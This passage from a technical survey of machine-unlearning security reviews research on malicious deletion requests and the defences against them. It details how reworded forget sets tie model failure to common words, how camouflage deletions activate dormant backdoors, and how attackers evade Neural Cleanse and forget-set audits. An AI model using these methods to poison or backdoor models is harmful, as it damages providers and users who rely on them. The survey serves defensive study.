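A score below 0.5 means that the altered images were usually closer to the stored originals than the honest copies were. JPEG compression discards detail that people are unlikely to notice but does not limit the pixel distance, whereas the attacker had to keep that distance within a strict limit. For example, if honest copies are 3 to 6 units from the original and altered images are 1 unit away, a threshold of 6 accepts them all. Any threshold low enough to reject the altered images also rejects every honest copy.

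Distance predicts harm poorly because it ignores direction. In the linear example, compression errors of length $\varepsilon$ would point in different directions and largely cancel when the provider summed them. The attacker's shifts have the same length, but their effects add up.

### Reversing the detector

A detector that is reliably wrong still provides information. If its AUROC is 0.2, reversing its verdicts raises the AUROC to 0.8, and the auditor would then reject images that are suspiciously close to the stored ones.

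A perfect copy is the closest possible image, so this rule would refuse the person who had kept the original file. An auditor could make an exception for identical images and refuse only those that are nearly identical. But the attacker can then make larger changes, until the altered images are as far from the originals as honest JPEG copies are. Larger changes give the attacker more freedom, so they should not weaken the attack and may even strengthen it. Huang and colleagues did not test a reversed detector, and their AUROC is for an attacker who was not trying to evade one.

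Looking at the kind of difference would be more promising. The provider could compress its stored image at the usual quality settings and check whether any of the results is identical to the submission. This would recognise many honestly submitted JPEGs without accepting any other alteration. It would still fail to recognise screenshots, cropped pictures and files that had passed through an unfamiliar program.

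### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if few requests are malicious. Suppose 10 of 100,000 requests are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Such a detector would normally have an AUROC above 0.9. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones (5% of 99,990), so only about one alarm in 560 is correct. If each alarm takes a person ten minutes to check, reviewing them all takes more than 800 hours. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest request in 11,000.

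These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how common malicious requests would be. Huang and colleagues themselves consider the present risk low because few companies offer unlearning yet. The false-alarm rate is also hard to estimate in advance. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that researchers usually test unlearning on random forget sets. But people have reasons for what they ask to delete. Someone who does not want a model to know about them may first request deletion of the records it classifies most confidently. Someone worried about privacy may choose the records whose presence in the training data is easiest to detect. A threshold that flags 5% of random forget sets could flag a much higher percentage of these requests.

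The harm from false alarms depends on how the provider responds to them. Refusing 5,000 honest people would be indefensible under the GDPR, but 5,000 false alarms may be tolerable if the provider only looks up the original record before going ahead.

### Exact hashes

Cryptographic hashes work very differently from the four image hashes, so the failure of the image hashes is not evidence of how a cryptographic hash would perform. A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short code of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same code. Changing one pixel gives an unrelated code. A provider that stores such a code for every training record can recognise every altered or invented record without keeping the data. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) therefore describes Huang and colleagues' attack as practical unless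 the provider has a safeguard such as hash-checking.

Accidental matches are too unlikely to matter. Xue (2026), in *OriginBlame*, a system for tracking who contributed which training records, calculates that the chance of any two among 220,000 records sharing a code is below $10^{-68}$. But an exact check would reject inexact copies submitted by honest people, including every re-encoded JPEG in Huang and colleagues' experiment and a text in which someone had changed a single space.

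One of Xue's experiments suggests how quickly edits break exact matches, although it used a provider's own files and involved no attacker. Xue edited 10% of the lines in a dataset, deleted 5% and added 5% new ones. Exact hashes then matched 85% to 87% of the lines with their earlier records. A second pass, which matched lines by similarity of meaning, recovered another 10% to 13%. A provider that used this second pass to approve submitted texts would again be tolerating inexact matches, which Huang and colleagues' attacker exploited.

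### Unlearning the provider's own copy

A provider that has kept its training data can use the submitted image only to search for the original, and then unlearn its own stored copy. Huang and colleagues propose this protocol as a remedy for the weakness of distance checks. The provider does not have to choose between strict and tolerant matching, because it removes the right record whether an honest person submits a compressed photograph or an attacker submits an altered one. The attacker's alterations never reach the unlearning procedure.

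The protocol still needs a limit on distance. Every image has a nearest neighbour in the archive, so without a limit a picture of random noise would cause the provider to delete an unrelated record. The provider also has to establish that the record belongs to the requester, or anyone with a copy of a stranger's photograph could have it removed. Hu and colleagues' cloud company could not use the protocol, because the company has no archive.

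An attacker who cannot alter records can still choose which ones to submit. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random selections of ten genuine CIFAR-10 images and unlearned each selection by gradient ascent. The model's error rate on the retained images was 3.8% after a typical selection was unlearned, but 30.9% after the worst one. An attacker who can estimate the effect of different selections would submit one that does similar damage.

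The worst selection came from the same random draw as all the others. An honest person choosing at random could have submitted it, and a selection about as bad should appear roughly once in 3,000 such requests. The auditor would have no reason to object to the images or to their match with the archive. An attacker restricted to their own records still has plenty of choice, since someone who contributed twenty images can pick ten of them in 184,756 ways. However, a small collection may contain no selection as bad as the worst in the whole dataset. Retraining from scratch does not remove the problem entirely. In a smaller experiment with exact unlearning, Huang and colleagues found that the choice of images mattered slightly more as the forget set grew.

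### Requests that contain no records

If the provider uses its own copy of a record, the requester doesn't need to submit one. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 work this way, although their designers mostly wanted to verify deletions. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys that subject. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system by Eisenhofer and others in which the provider proves that it trained the model as claimed, that it carried out a deletion, and that the deleted record is no longer in the dataset. The provider keeps one list of hashes for the training data and another for unlearned data. A deletion moves a hash from the first list to the second, which can't be done for an altered record because its hash isn't on the first list.

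*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does consider malicious requesters. It assumes that data owners may submit modified data or request deletions to harm the model, and that the provider may be tempted to keep data it has promised to unlearn. The system relies on commitments, which are short published values that hide the data but prevent anyone from changing them later. To make a request, an owner privately tells the provider the positions of the records to delete in her committed dataset. The provider retrains without them and publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify the retraining without seeing the data or the model. Wang and colleagues add that Eisenhofer's lists reveal how many records people have deleted and which ones, and that their own method avoids this.

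Commitments must be made before training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) relies on them, citing the limits of membership inference and similar tests run after training. A commitment also does not show that the data are harmless, since it can cover poisoned records as well as genuine ones.

Xue's system goes further and lets the requester give only a name. The provider records each contributor's identity as it processes the data and can later produce a forget set of everything the named person contributed. In tests on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia, this slowed data processing by 1.3% to 19%, depending on the software and the amount of data. Xue notes that providers cannot add these identity records to a dataset they have already built, and that the system relies on authorship information from the original source, such as Wikipedia's edit history.

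When records have several authors, requiring proof of authorship is a weak limit on how much one person can have removed. Xue gives the contributor of a single line the same right of withdrawal as the contributor of an entire dataset, and a withdrawal covers every record that lists that person as an author. In a sample of 10,000 records, one automated account that maintains links had contributed to 7,953. Xue presents this figure as evidence of precision, since the alternative was to discard all 10,000. But someone who had made small edits to thousands of pages could also have all those pages removed from the model, with valid proof of authorship for each.

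*Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (Quan and Montana, 2026) shows more directly what ownership checks can and cannot stop. In the federated system it studies, participants keep their data and send the server numerical summaries. The server adds these to its totals or subtracts them, then sends everyone an updated classifier. The result equals retraining only if participants delete nothing but their own current data. Quan and Montana simulated a server that did not verify this. A malicious participant submitted known changes, observed how the classifier changed, and worked out the server's hidden totals before and after someone else's deletion. The difference revealed what that person had deleted. When the server sent out the classifier at high precision, the attacker recovered the label of every deleted record tested and could also reverse the deletion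 by resubmitting the deleted summary.

Ownership checks would block the made-up submissions and the reversal, but they would not stop a participant from learning about the totals by adding genuine data of their own. Made-up submissions were also easy to recognise by their size, while most of the genuine additions, examined individually, looked like honest ones. To protect against the genuine additions, Quan and Montana suggest that the server send updates less often, combine several changes in each, publish only part of the classifier or add noise to it.

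## Harmful forget sets made of ordinary text

A provider can check a submission by hash or by distance only if the training data contains an original to compare it with, and for a language model it may not. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop answering questions about her has probably never seen the training corpus, and the model may have learned about her from hundreds of pages that other people wrote. So she submits her own description of herself, or a list of questions and answers. Her request is honest, but it matches nothing in the training data.

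*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* explains that research benchmarks differ in whether the original training texts are available. Some, including TOFU, first train a model on a set of texts and then have it unlearn part of them, so the originals exist. Others, such as RWKU, which covers well-known people, target knowledge that the model already had. Many requests to a deployed service would resemble those in RWKU. However, a newspaper can submit the articles it wants removed, and a provider that kept its training corpus can search for them there. Otherwise the auditor has little evidence except the submitted text, and a harmful text can look entirely ordinary.

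### Tying forgetting to common words

*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies a requester who writes the forget set but does not control the unlearning method. The requester rewords some entries so that a common word such as "please" appears more often, without changing their subject or facts. After unlearning, the model answers most questions about as well as it would after an honest request, but it often fails when a question contains the chosen word, so ordinary users trigger the failure without knowing it.

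The attack works partly because unlearned models tend to overreact to anything connected with the forget set. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned a book called "Watermelon on the Moon". If a user asks who wrote the book and where the Eiffel Tower is, the model fails on both questions, although it still contains the information about the Eiffel Tower. On their account, unlearning by further training teaches the model to treat words from the forget set as a signal to respond as if it lacked the information or to make something up, rather than erasing the knowledge.

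The unlearning loss also makes no distinction between the words that carry the information and the words around them. For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, gradient ascent minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_t$. Take the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". One term in the sum lowers the probability of "Watermelon" after "The author of", a phrase with nothing specific to the book in it. A later term lowers the probability of "born" after a prefix that contains both "author" and the title, and nothing in the loss makes the model associate the penalty with the title alone. If a common word appears in many entries, many terms of the sum link it to forgetting.

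A retain term should counteract this, but only if the retain set contains the same common words in similar positions, which isn't guaranteed. Ren and colleagues followed the model through training and found that it began to treat the common word as a signal at about the same step as it began to forget the target.

### How much damage the altered requests did

Ren and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral v0.3 (7 billion) on TOFU, then had them unlearn 5% or 10% of it. They tested gradient ascent with a retain term, NPO, and IDK, which trains the model to answer "I don't know". They scored the models by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer that appears, in order, in the model's output, where 1 is perfect. They averaged this score over retained TOFU questions and questions about real authors and world facts.

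The table shows the scores on questions that contain the common word, after the model unlearned 10% of TOFU. The last column shows the result of a remedy that Ren and colleagues propose.

| Model | Unlearning method | Honest request | Altered request | Altered request, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ascent with retain term | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NPO | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.734 |
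| Llama 3.1 8B | IDK | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.596 |
| Mistral 7B | Ascent with retain term | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | NPO | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.198 |
| Mistral 7B | IDK | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.373 |

The altered requests changed the score by no more than 0.05 on questions without the word. The model also forgot the target about as well as after an honest request. The update would therefore pass a deletion verifier, as well as an accuracy test whose questions did not include the word. The inserted words made up only about 2% of the tokens in the forget set.

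The scores varied a lot between runs. When Llama unlearned 5% of TOFU by ascent with a retain term, the average score on questions with the word was 0.236 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.270. Some runs must have done much less damage than average, so an attacker who gets only one attempt could not count on the result.

The attack was weaker on RWKU, which is closer to a real service because the models already knew about the people in it. The provider unlearned one celebrity at a time, and Ren and colleagues tested the model on questions about another. With ascent and a retain term, the altered request lowered the score on prompts containing the chosen word by 31% on Llama and 51% on Mistral. With NPO, the drops were 15% and 27%. Training only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save computation, did not prevent the attack on TOFU, where Llama's score with the ascent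 method fell from 0.737 to 0.093.

### A remedy that changes the update

Ren and colleagues' remedy, scope-aware unlearning, leaves the forget set alone and changes the objective. It joins a prompt $x_f$ from the forget set to a prompt $x$ from the retain set and trains the model to give the correct answer $y$ to the retained part:

$$\min_\theta \; L_u(\theta) + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_f \oplus x)\big]$$

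Here $L_u$ is the original unlearning objective, $\oplus$ joins the two prompts, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the new term. The model learns not to fail at an unrelated question just because the prompt contains words from the forget set. The provider does not need to know which words an attacker chose, or whether there was an attacker.

On Llama, the remedy brought the scores back to the level of an honest request or above it. Mistral recovered much less. With NPO, its score rose from 0.012 to 0.198, compared with 0.556 after an honest request, and its score on questions without the word fell from 0.584 to 0.438. The remedy can also weaken the forgetting. With the ascent method, Llama reproduced almost nothing of the target before the remedy (0.008) and noticeably more with it (0.199). Ren and colleagues used values of $\eta$ from 2 to 40, depending on the model, the method and the data.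 A provider that did not know the attacker's word could not measure the damage directly when choosing a value.

The Llama results also show, in a real language model, that the same forget set can be harmful in one situation and harmless in another, which is the third premise of the argument against forget-set audits. The altered forget set cut the score on questions containing the word by about 70% with plain NPO but had no measurable effect on that score with the remedy.

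### The same effect without an attacker

Unlearning can turn words into triggers even when everyone involved is honest. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) had models unlearn hazardous biology and computer security knowledge from WMDP, a benchmark made for that purpose. They then tested the models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on general subjects. In an altered version, they replaced one wrong answer in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. The correct answer was still there, and the new wrong answer was usually absurd.

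The original model, Zephyr-7B, scored slightly higher on the altered test (59.8%) than on the unaltered one (58.4%), presumably because the absurd answer was easy to rule out. The unlearned models did far worse on the altered test. Methods that push the model's internal representations of the forget texts towards random values lowered accuracy by 23% on average relative to the original model, and methods based on preference optimisation, including NPO, lowered it by 43%. One model fell to 24.9%, about what guessing among four answers would achieve, although it still answered 53.5% of the unaltered questions correctly.

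Dang and colleagues describe unlearning itself as a kind of backdoor training. The forget set plays the part of the poisoned data, its words are the triggers, and confused output is the target behaviour. They model the effect of a forget-set word as random noise added to the model's internal representation of a question. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\eta$ in every direction (a different $\eta$ from the one in the remedy above), the resulting change in the output is approximately

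$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \eta J^\top J)$$

where $J$ measures how strongly the output depends on the representation. More noise makes the output more erratic. The experiments agree with this: the harder a method pushed the forget texts towards random values, the lower the accuracy on the altered test. A provider that tries to unlearn thoroughly may therefore create stronger triggers.

Their remedy adds random noise to the retained examples during unlearning to make the model less sensitive to disturbances. On average it recovered 66% of the lost accuracy for methods that randomise representations and 52% for preference optimisation, but results for individual methods ranged from 18.5% to 91.4%. The mathematical guarantee is weak, because by their formula the probability that the new model resists the effect of a forget-set word never exceeds one half. The treated models also relearned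 the hazardous knowledge faster when trained on samples of it.

Honest requests can also cause other kinds of collateral damage. Ko et al. (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated questions to find gaps that standard benchmarks miss. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of these questions, which the original model could answer. The questions were designed to find failures, so the figure does not describe everyday use. *SAUL* (2026), which proposes stopping unlearning once the model has forgotten enough, warns that a provider can cause such damage by setting the threshold for forgetting too aggressively.

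An auditor who finds that a word disrupts the updated model therefore cannot conclude that the requester meant it to. The word itself does provide some evidence about the forget set. In most of Ren and colleagues' experiments, an honest request left the model no more than about 0.06 worse on questions with the common word than on questions without it, though the gap was about 0.16 for IDK on Llama when they trained only a small set of added parameters. A collapse on "SARS-CoV-2" after unlearning virology is a normal side effect, whereas a collapse on "please" suggests that the forget set contained that word unusually often. But that frequency doesn't establish intent, because a very polite person could have written the same text as an attacker.

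### When the attacker carries out the unlearning

In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted a more conventional backdoor in an unlearned language model. The model appears to have forgotten the target, but recovers it when the input contains a hidden trigger. The attacker performs the unlearning rather than requesting it, and could be a company that takes a publicly released model, claims to have removed copyrighted or dangerous material, and publishes the result.

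The attacker adds the trigger to some of the forget texts and trains the model to keep giving the correct answers to those while forgetting the rest. This requires control of the training objective. A requester could not do it by submitting texts that contain the trigger, because an honest provider would unlearn those texts too.

Shang and colleagues tested the backdoor attack on models that had learned passages from the Harry Potter books. The original model scored 99.7 out of 100 for reproducing the text word for word, and ordinary unlearning with NPO reduced this to zero. The backdoored model scored 0.02 without the trigger and 90.7 with it. On questions about hazardous biology, a backdoored model using a different unlearning method answered 31.6% correctly without the trigger and 58.1% with it, compared with about 66% for the original model. The attack was weaker on news articles. With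 one method, the trigger raised the score for knowledge of the articles only from 42.1 to 43.7.

The work supports the claim about forget-set audits only indirectly. It shows that an unlearned language model can pass the usual tests while hiding a behaviour, so a provider should not take good test results as proof that a request was harmless. But the work does not show that a requester can produce such a model by choosing the texts to be forgotten. A forget-set audit would not help against this attack either, because the attacker would be the one running it. Shang and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating an unlearned model also test whether triggers bring the knowledge back, and that publishers of such models report the results.

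### Checks on the text that researchers have tried

Perplexity is an obvious measure of whether a text looks natural. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high when a language model assigns low probability to the text's tokens. If the auditor uses a fixed language model, the check depends only on the forget set. Ren and colleagues tested a similar check by removing the forget-set entries with the highest loss and running the unlearning on the rest. They removed the same proportion of entries as the attacker had altered.

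They call the result ineffective, which is a little harsh. Averaged over the three unlearning methods, the score on questions with the common word was 0.336 on Llama and 0.181 on Mistral, compared with 0.180 and 0.087 without any defence and 0.637 and 0.466 after an honest request. Removing high-loss entries thus recovered about a third of the lost performance on Llama and a quarter on Mistral. Part of this recovery may be due to the smaller forget set. Most of the damage remained because a question with "please" in it is natural English and so has fairly low perplexity. A perplexity check is better suited to garbled text or random characters.

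Checking the type of content has also worked poorly against attackers who prepare for it. Song, Kim and colleagues showed in *Refusal Is Not an Option* (USENIX Security 2025) that apparently legitimate unlearning requests can weaken the safety training that makes a language model refuse harmful instructions. As a defence, they first gave the provider three automatic classifiers to confirm that the submitted texts contained private information, fake news or copyrighted material. Malicious requests could still get through, because a text can contain the type of material that justifies a request and also contain something else.

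A classifier built to recognise this attack did much better, catching an average of 92.7% of malicious cases (its recall). Recall does not measure how many honest requests the classifier would refuse, which matters a great deal if attacks are rare. The classifier also looks for one kind of content, and texts of the sort Ren and colleagues used contain none of it, so there is no reason to expect the classifier to recognise them.

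### Checks that are only plausible

Comparing word frequencies should be a better way to detect an attack that works by raising them. Promptfoo's *Stealthy Unlearning Degradation*, an entry in a catalogue of language-model vulnerabilities, recommends checking the forget set for anomalous token frequencies but reports no test of the idea. A rough calculation suggests it could work, even when the attack is inconspicuous to someone reading the entries one at a time. In a forget set of 10,000 words, a 2% addition is about 200 words. Suppose 50 of these are the same word, which normally appears 10 times in a text of this length. If occurrences were independent, the count would typically vary by only about 3 from one text to the next, so a count of 60 would stand out clearly.

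In real texts, however, occurrences of a word are not independent. A person's business letters may contain "please" on every page, and a transcript of instructions may be full of "then". The auditor would have to compare the forget set with texts of the same kind, and the requester largely decides what kind of text to submit. An attacker who knows about the check could also spread the additions over many common words or make fewer additions. Either change would probably weaken the attack, but the value of the check depends on how much, and nobody seems to have measured that.

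A topic or scope check tests whether each entry concerns the subject of the request. It would catch padding, such as cooking recipes in a request about a novelist, and texts about other people. Ren and colleagues' altered entries would pass, because each is still about its original subject. A stricter version could apply the unlearning loss only to the words in each entry that carry the information. Ren and colleagues considered removing common words from the unlearning signal but judged it difficult in practice. They note that common words are often hard to separate from target knowledge, since the "1988" in the example sentence could be part of that knowledge or just a common number.

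The provider could also have a language model review the whole forget set. It might detect an odd phrase shared by many entries, or a passage unrelated to the stated reason for the request. It could apply the other checks at the same time and explain to a human why it flagged an entry. But an attacker can run a similar model beforehand and submit only texts that pass. The submitted text might also contain instructions meant to mislead the reviewer. Tests against attackers who know about the reviewer would be needed to measure how much it adds.

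Frequency counts and language-model reviews may be most useful if the provider does not have to decide whether to refuse a request. If a word is suspiciously common, the provider can rephrase the entries without it and unlearn the rephrased versions, much as it could unlearn its own stored copy of an image. This removes the words an attacker added without harming a requester who was only being polite. The provider still has to find the right words to remove, unless it replaces the submitted texts altogether.

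## Clean deletions that complete an earlier poisoning

Rewriting a suspicious text, or unlearning the provider's own copy of an image, removes whatever the requester added to it. These defenses don't stop a requester who planned for the deletion when contributing the records and submits them exactly as they entered training. In the five-record example, two genuine records outvoted two poisoned ones until the provider deleted the genuine ones. Researchers have been building the same kind of attack against neural networks since 2022. In most versions, the deleted records carry the attacker's trigger or some other mark that an auditor could look for, but in others they are ordinary pictures.

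### How one group of records hides another

The attacker usually contributes two groups of training records. Poison records train the model to connect a trigger with the attacker's chosen class. Camouflage records contain the same trigger or a similar one but have correct labels, so they train the model to ignore it. A model trained on both behaves normally, and the provider tests and releases it. The attacker later asks the provider to delete the camouflage records.

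A simple sum shows why the effect can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose that each of $n_p$ poison records raises the model's score for the attacker's class by $a$ whenever the trigger is present, and each of $n_c$ camouflage records lowers it by $b$. The net effect on the score is

$$s = a\,n_p - b\,n_c$$

Each deletion raises $s$ by $b$, but the model gives the attacker's answer only once $s$ exceeds the lead that the correct class would otherwise have.

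Influences do not add up so neatly in real networks, but Zhang, Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*. They deleted the camouflage samples (which they call "mitigation samples") in ten equal batches and retrained the model from scratch after each. Averaged over four image datasets, the attack success rate rose by 9.6 percentage points over the first five batches and by 72 over the last five.

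More camouflage hides the backdoor better. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of camouflage records on CIFAR-10. With half as many camouflage records as poison records, the attack succeeded on 35.1% of images with the trigger before deletion, and unlearning raised that to 79.6%. With three times as many, unlearning raised the rate from 12.7% to 87.9%.

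In the second case the attacker withdrew only 250 of about 1,500 camouflage images. The provider used a form of gradient ascent, which can overshoot and reverse a record's influence, so a small request could have a large effect. However, overshooting is impossible when the provider retrains the affected shards, yet 250 deletions worked just as well there, and the simple sum does not explain why.

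### From one test image to any image with a trigger

Di, Douglas and colleagues introduced camouflaged poisoning in *Hidden Poison* (2022). The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular test image and contributes only correctly labeled records. The paper demonstrates the attack on CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet. The attack requires detailed knowledge of the model. *UBA-ORL* (2026), which reviews the later work, adds that the attack's method of building camouflage assumes the provider retrains.

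Zhang and colleagues removed the attacker's need to know the model or the rest of the training data. When the target was a single image and its near copies, 5 poison records and at most 15 camouflage records were enough. The success rate rose from 0 to 100% on all four datasets after the provider retrained without the camouflage. A second version works on any image that contains a small white square. On CIFAR-10 it took 300 poison and 100 camouflage records, and deleting the camouflage raised the success rate from 0.5% to 77.7%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 87%.

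Sharding made this attack harder because the attacker had to influence several separately trained components. With nine shards, the attacker needed 1,500 poison and 1,000 camouflage records on CIFAR-10. Sharding also lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 78.4%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested a poisoning attack that uses no camouflage. The attacker hides a faint trigger in up to 1% of the training images, all of them correctly labelled pictures of the target class. With so little poison, the backdoor starts out weak, and the attacker strengthens it by choosing which uploads to withdraw. With 1% poison, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 37.4% before the request. An attacker who had contributed a tenth of the training data raised it to 58.4%, and one who had contributed half raised it to 86.3%. Withdrawing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it to 31.2% and 26.7% respectively,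 so the result depended on the selection. The attacker may withdraw any of their uploads but has little reason to pick the poisoned ones, since removing them should weaken the backdoor.

*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) made each camouflage record more effective by using influence functions, which estimate how a small change to one training record would alter the model's loss on another input. The attacker computes these on a substitute model and adjusts the camouflage to counteract the backdoor more strongly. The attack worked both when the provider retrained from scratch and when it used approximate unlearning methods. The approximate methods raised the attack's success rate from about 22% to more than 80%, while accuracy fell by less than four points. The attack did not work with every trigger, and one type succeeded only 5.2% of the time on a dataset of traffic signs.

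*BadFU* (2025) extends the idea from ordinary image classifiers to federated learning, and *UBA-ORL* extends it to systems that learn how to act from recorded behaviour.

The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10. The settings differ too much for the rows to rank them by strength.

| Attack | What the deleted records contain | Provider's method | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
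| Zhang and colleagues, white square | The trigger, with correct labels | Full retraining | 0.5% | 77.7% |
| Huang, Mao and Zhong, simple trigger | The trigger and a faint adjustment, with correct labels | Full retraining | 21.9% | 100% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, 1% poison, a tenth of the data | A selection of the attacker's uploads | Approximate | 37.4% | 58.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | A faint mark that differs from image to image, with correct labels | Retraining of shards | 8.9% | 89.0% |
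| Arazzi and colleagues | No mark | Five approximate methods | 28.3% | 78.2% to 92.7% |

### Deleted records that carry a mark

A provenance check does not stop an attacker from deleting marked camouflage. The attacker added the mark before training, so the submitted file matches the stored one exactly, and the attacker did contribute it.

A forget-set audit has a better chance. If a hundred pictures of unrelated objects all have a pale square in the same corner, a reviewer can notice this without seeing the model or the training data. Song, Zhao and colleagues warn in *Injection, Attack and Erasure* that existing attacks of this kind leave traces that static analysis may detect. But attackers can make the traces harder to find. *ReVeil* (2025) adds random noise to its camouflage. Zhao and colleagues use a network to generate a different faint mark for every image, so there is no common pattern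 to search for. Their example images look ordinary, but the researchers did not test whether a detector could tell marked images from unmarked ones.

The two checks that Zhang and colleagues proposed use the model's response to the submitted records, which makes them contextual audits. Poison and camouflage pull the model in opposite directions, so the model should be less certain about camouflage than about ordinary training images. They measured uncertainty by the Gini impurity

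$$1 - \sum_{c} p_c^2$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $c$. It is 0 when the model is certain and 0.9 when ten classes are equally likely.

For the single-image attack, the AUROC before any deletion was between 0.91 and 1, depending on the dataset. For the white-square attack, it was between 0.77 and 0.92, falling to between 0.65 and 0.79 with five shards. A provider with shards can use the other check, which compares the probabilities that the separate components assign to a record's correct class. A component that trained on a camouflage record should assign that class a higher probability than the others do. With five shards, this check scored between 0.76 and 0.85.

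These scores are for single records. A provider can average them across a request, which should help a great deal if the whole request is camouflage. If the uncertainty scores were independent and normally distributed with equal spread, averaging ten records would raise an AUROC of 0.77 to about 0.99. But the scores within an honest request are probably not independent. If someone asks to delete ten blurred photographs they uploaded, the predictions for all ten would be uncertain because of the blur. Zhang and colleagues compared camouflage with randomly selected clean records, which are easier to distinguish from camouflage than such a request would be.

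An attacker who knows about the checks can also make camouflage that the model learns well. Huang, Mao and Zhong tested UBA-Inf against both checks, among other defences, and describe its camouflage as able to evade existing detectors and filters.

### A forget set of ordinary pictures

In the attack by Arazzi and colleagues, the attacker poisons about 5% of the training data and spreads the trigger over several classes so that no single class carries a strong signal. The attacker then asks the provider to unlearn only clean images, so the forget set contains no trigger.

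There is no camouflage in the usual sense, so the clean images have to serve as camouflage. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to recognise the object from a clean image, but learns from its poisoned twin both to recognise the object and to respond to the trigger. Unlearning the clean image would then weaken what the model learned about the object and leave the trigger with more influence over the result.

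Arazzi and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets with five approximate unlearning methods. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 28.3% before the request and between 78.2% and 92.7% after it, depending on the method. Elsewhere they report a starting rate of 39.1% for CIFAR-10. If that is the right baseline, the request added between 39 and 54 points instead of between 50 and 64. The increase is large either way, but the backdoor already worked on more than a quarter of the images with the trigger before the request.

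The paper is also inconsistent about what the attacker can access, which makes it hard to judge who could carry out the attack. An ordinary contributor has much less control over the training data than someone who can see or edit the whole collection. In CIFAR-10, 5% of the training set is 2,500 images, which is a lot for one person to contribute unnoticed.

### Why defences at the training stage miss it

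A provider can look for backdoors before it releases a model. Neural Cleanse, a widely used method, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images of every other class to a given class. It does this for each class and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small pattern. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of an input that is enough to produce the model's answer, because a trigger tends to be small. I-BAU repeatedly finds a perturbation that misleads the model on many inputs and trains the model to resist it, without trying to decide whether there is a backdoor.

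Arazzi and colleagues tested all three on CIFAR-10 with Fisher forgetting, an approximate method that changes the model's weights according to how much the remaining data depend on them. The success rate after unlearning was 87.7% with Neural Cleanse and 88.6% with Cognitive Distillation. With I-BAU it was 59.4%, still about twice the starting rate.

Spreading the trigger over several classes probably helps the attack evade Neural Cleanse, which looks for one class that stands out. I-BAU doesn't depend on finding such an outlier, which may be why it did better. But its partial success would not satisfy a provider, because the attacker would still get the intended answer more than half the time.

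The attacks with camouflage evade the same scans for a different reason: the backdoor hardly works before the deletion. Zhang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their models before any deletion and found an average anomaly score of 1.06, where a score above 2 indicates a backdoor. A second scan, which shuffles parts of the network and measures how far its output shifts, had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

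Huang, Mao and Zhong tried 25 combinations of poison and camouflage on CIFAR-10, and Neural Cleanse flagged two of them. Both had 1,000 poison records and no more than 400 camouflage records. With 600 camouflage records, the same poison went undetected. An attacker can therefore hide the poison by adding more camouflage records, although the extra uploads may also attract attention.

Looking for poisoned records instead of a poisoned model did not work much better. Liu, Wang and colleagues ran two detectors on the training images in their attack with poisoning, and the attack still had a high success rate.

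Zhao and colleagues tried pruning, which removes the neurons that respond least to ordinary images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. They pruned the dormant model and, separately, the model after the deletion. In the dormant model, the backdoor's success rate stayed low, as it would have without pruning. This doesn't show whether pruning before release would have protected a provider from the later deletion. Testing that would require pruning the dormant model and then carrying out the deletion request.

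All these defences act before the request or on the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary scans should work again once the backdoor is active, but the provider would have to run one after every deletion.

### What nobody has measured

Arazzi and colleagues did not test a forget-set audit, so the argument that one would fail rests on how the attack is built. The images submitted for deletion are genuine, correctly labelled and free of triggers, so an auditor who examines them one by one would find nothing wrong. That is a good reason to expect an audit to fail, but an auditor can also look at the request as a whole. If it contained one clean image for every poisoned one, it would cover 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, and its size could look odd. The mix of classes could also look odd if honest people tend to delete images of one kind.

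Ma and colleagues measured something similar for the attack in which benign records carry information from many others. They ran several detectors of poisoned data on CIFAR-10, including SPECTRE, which looks for records whose internal representations differ from the rest. Records from two older backdoor attacks stood out clearly even when rare, but none of these detectors could identify the benign records. This makes it more credible that clean images would pass inspection, but the benign records serve a different attack, and the detectors rely on a trained model as well as the records.

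Arazzi and colleagues also did not include a model retrained from scratch for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from losing the clean images and how much from the approximate method used to remove them.

### Whether the clean images were training records

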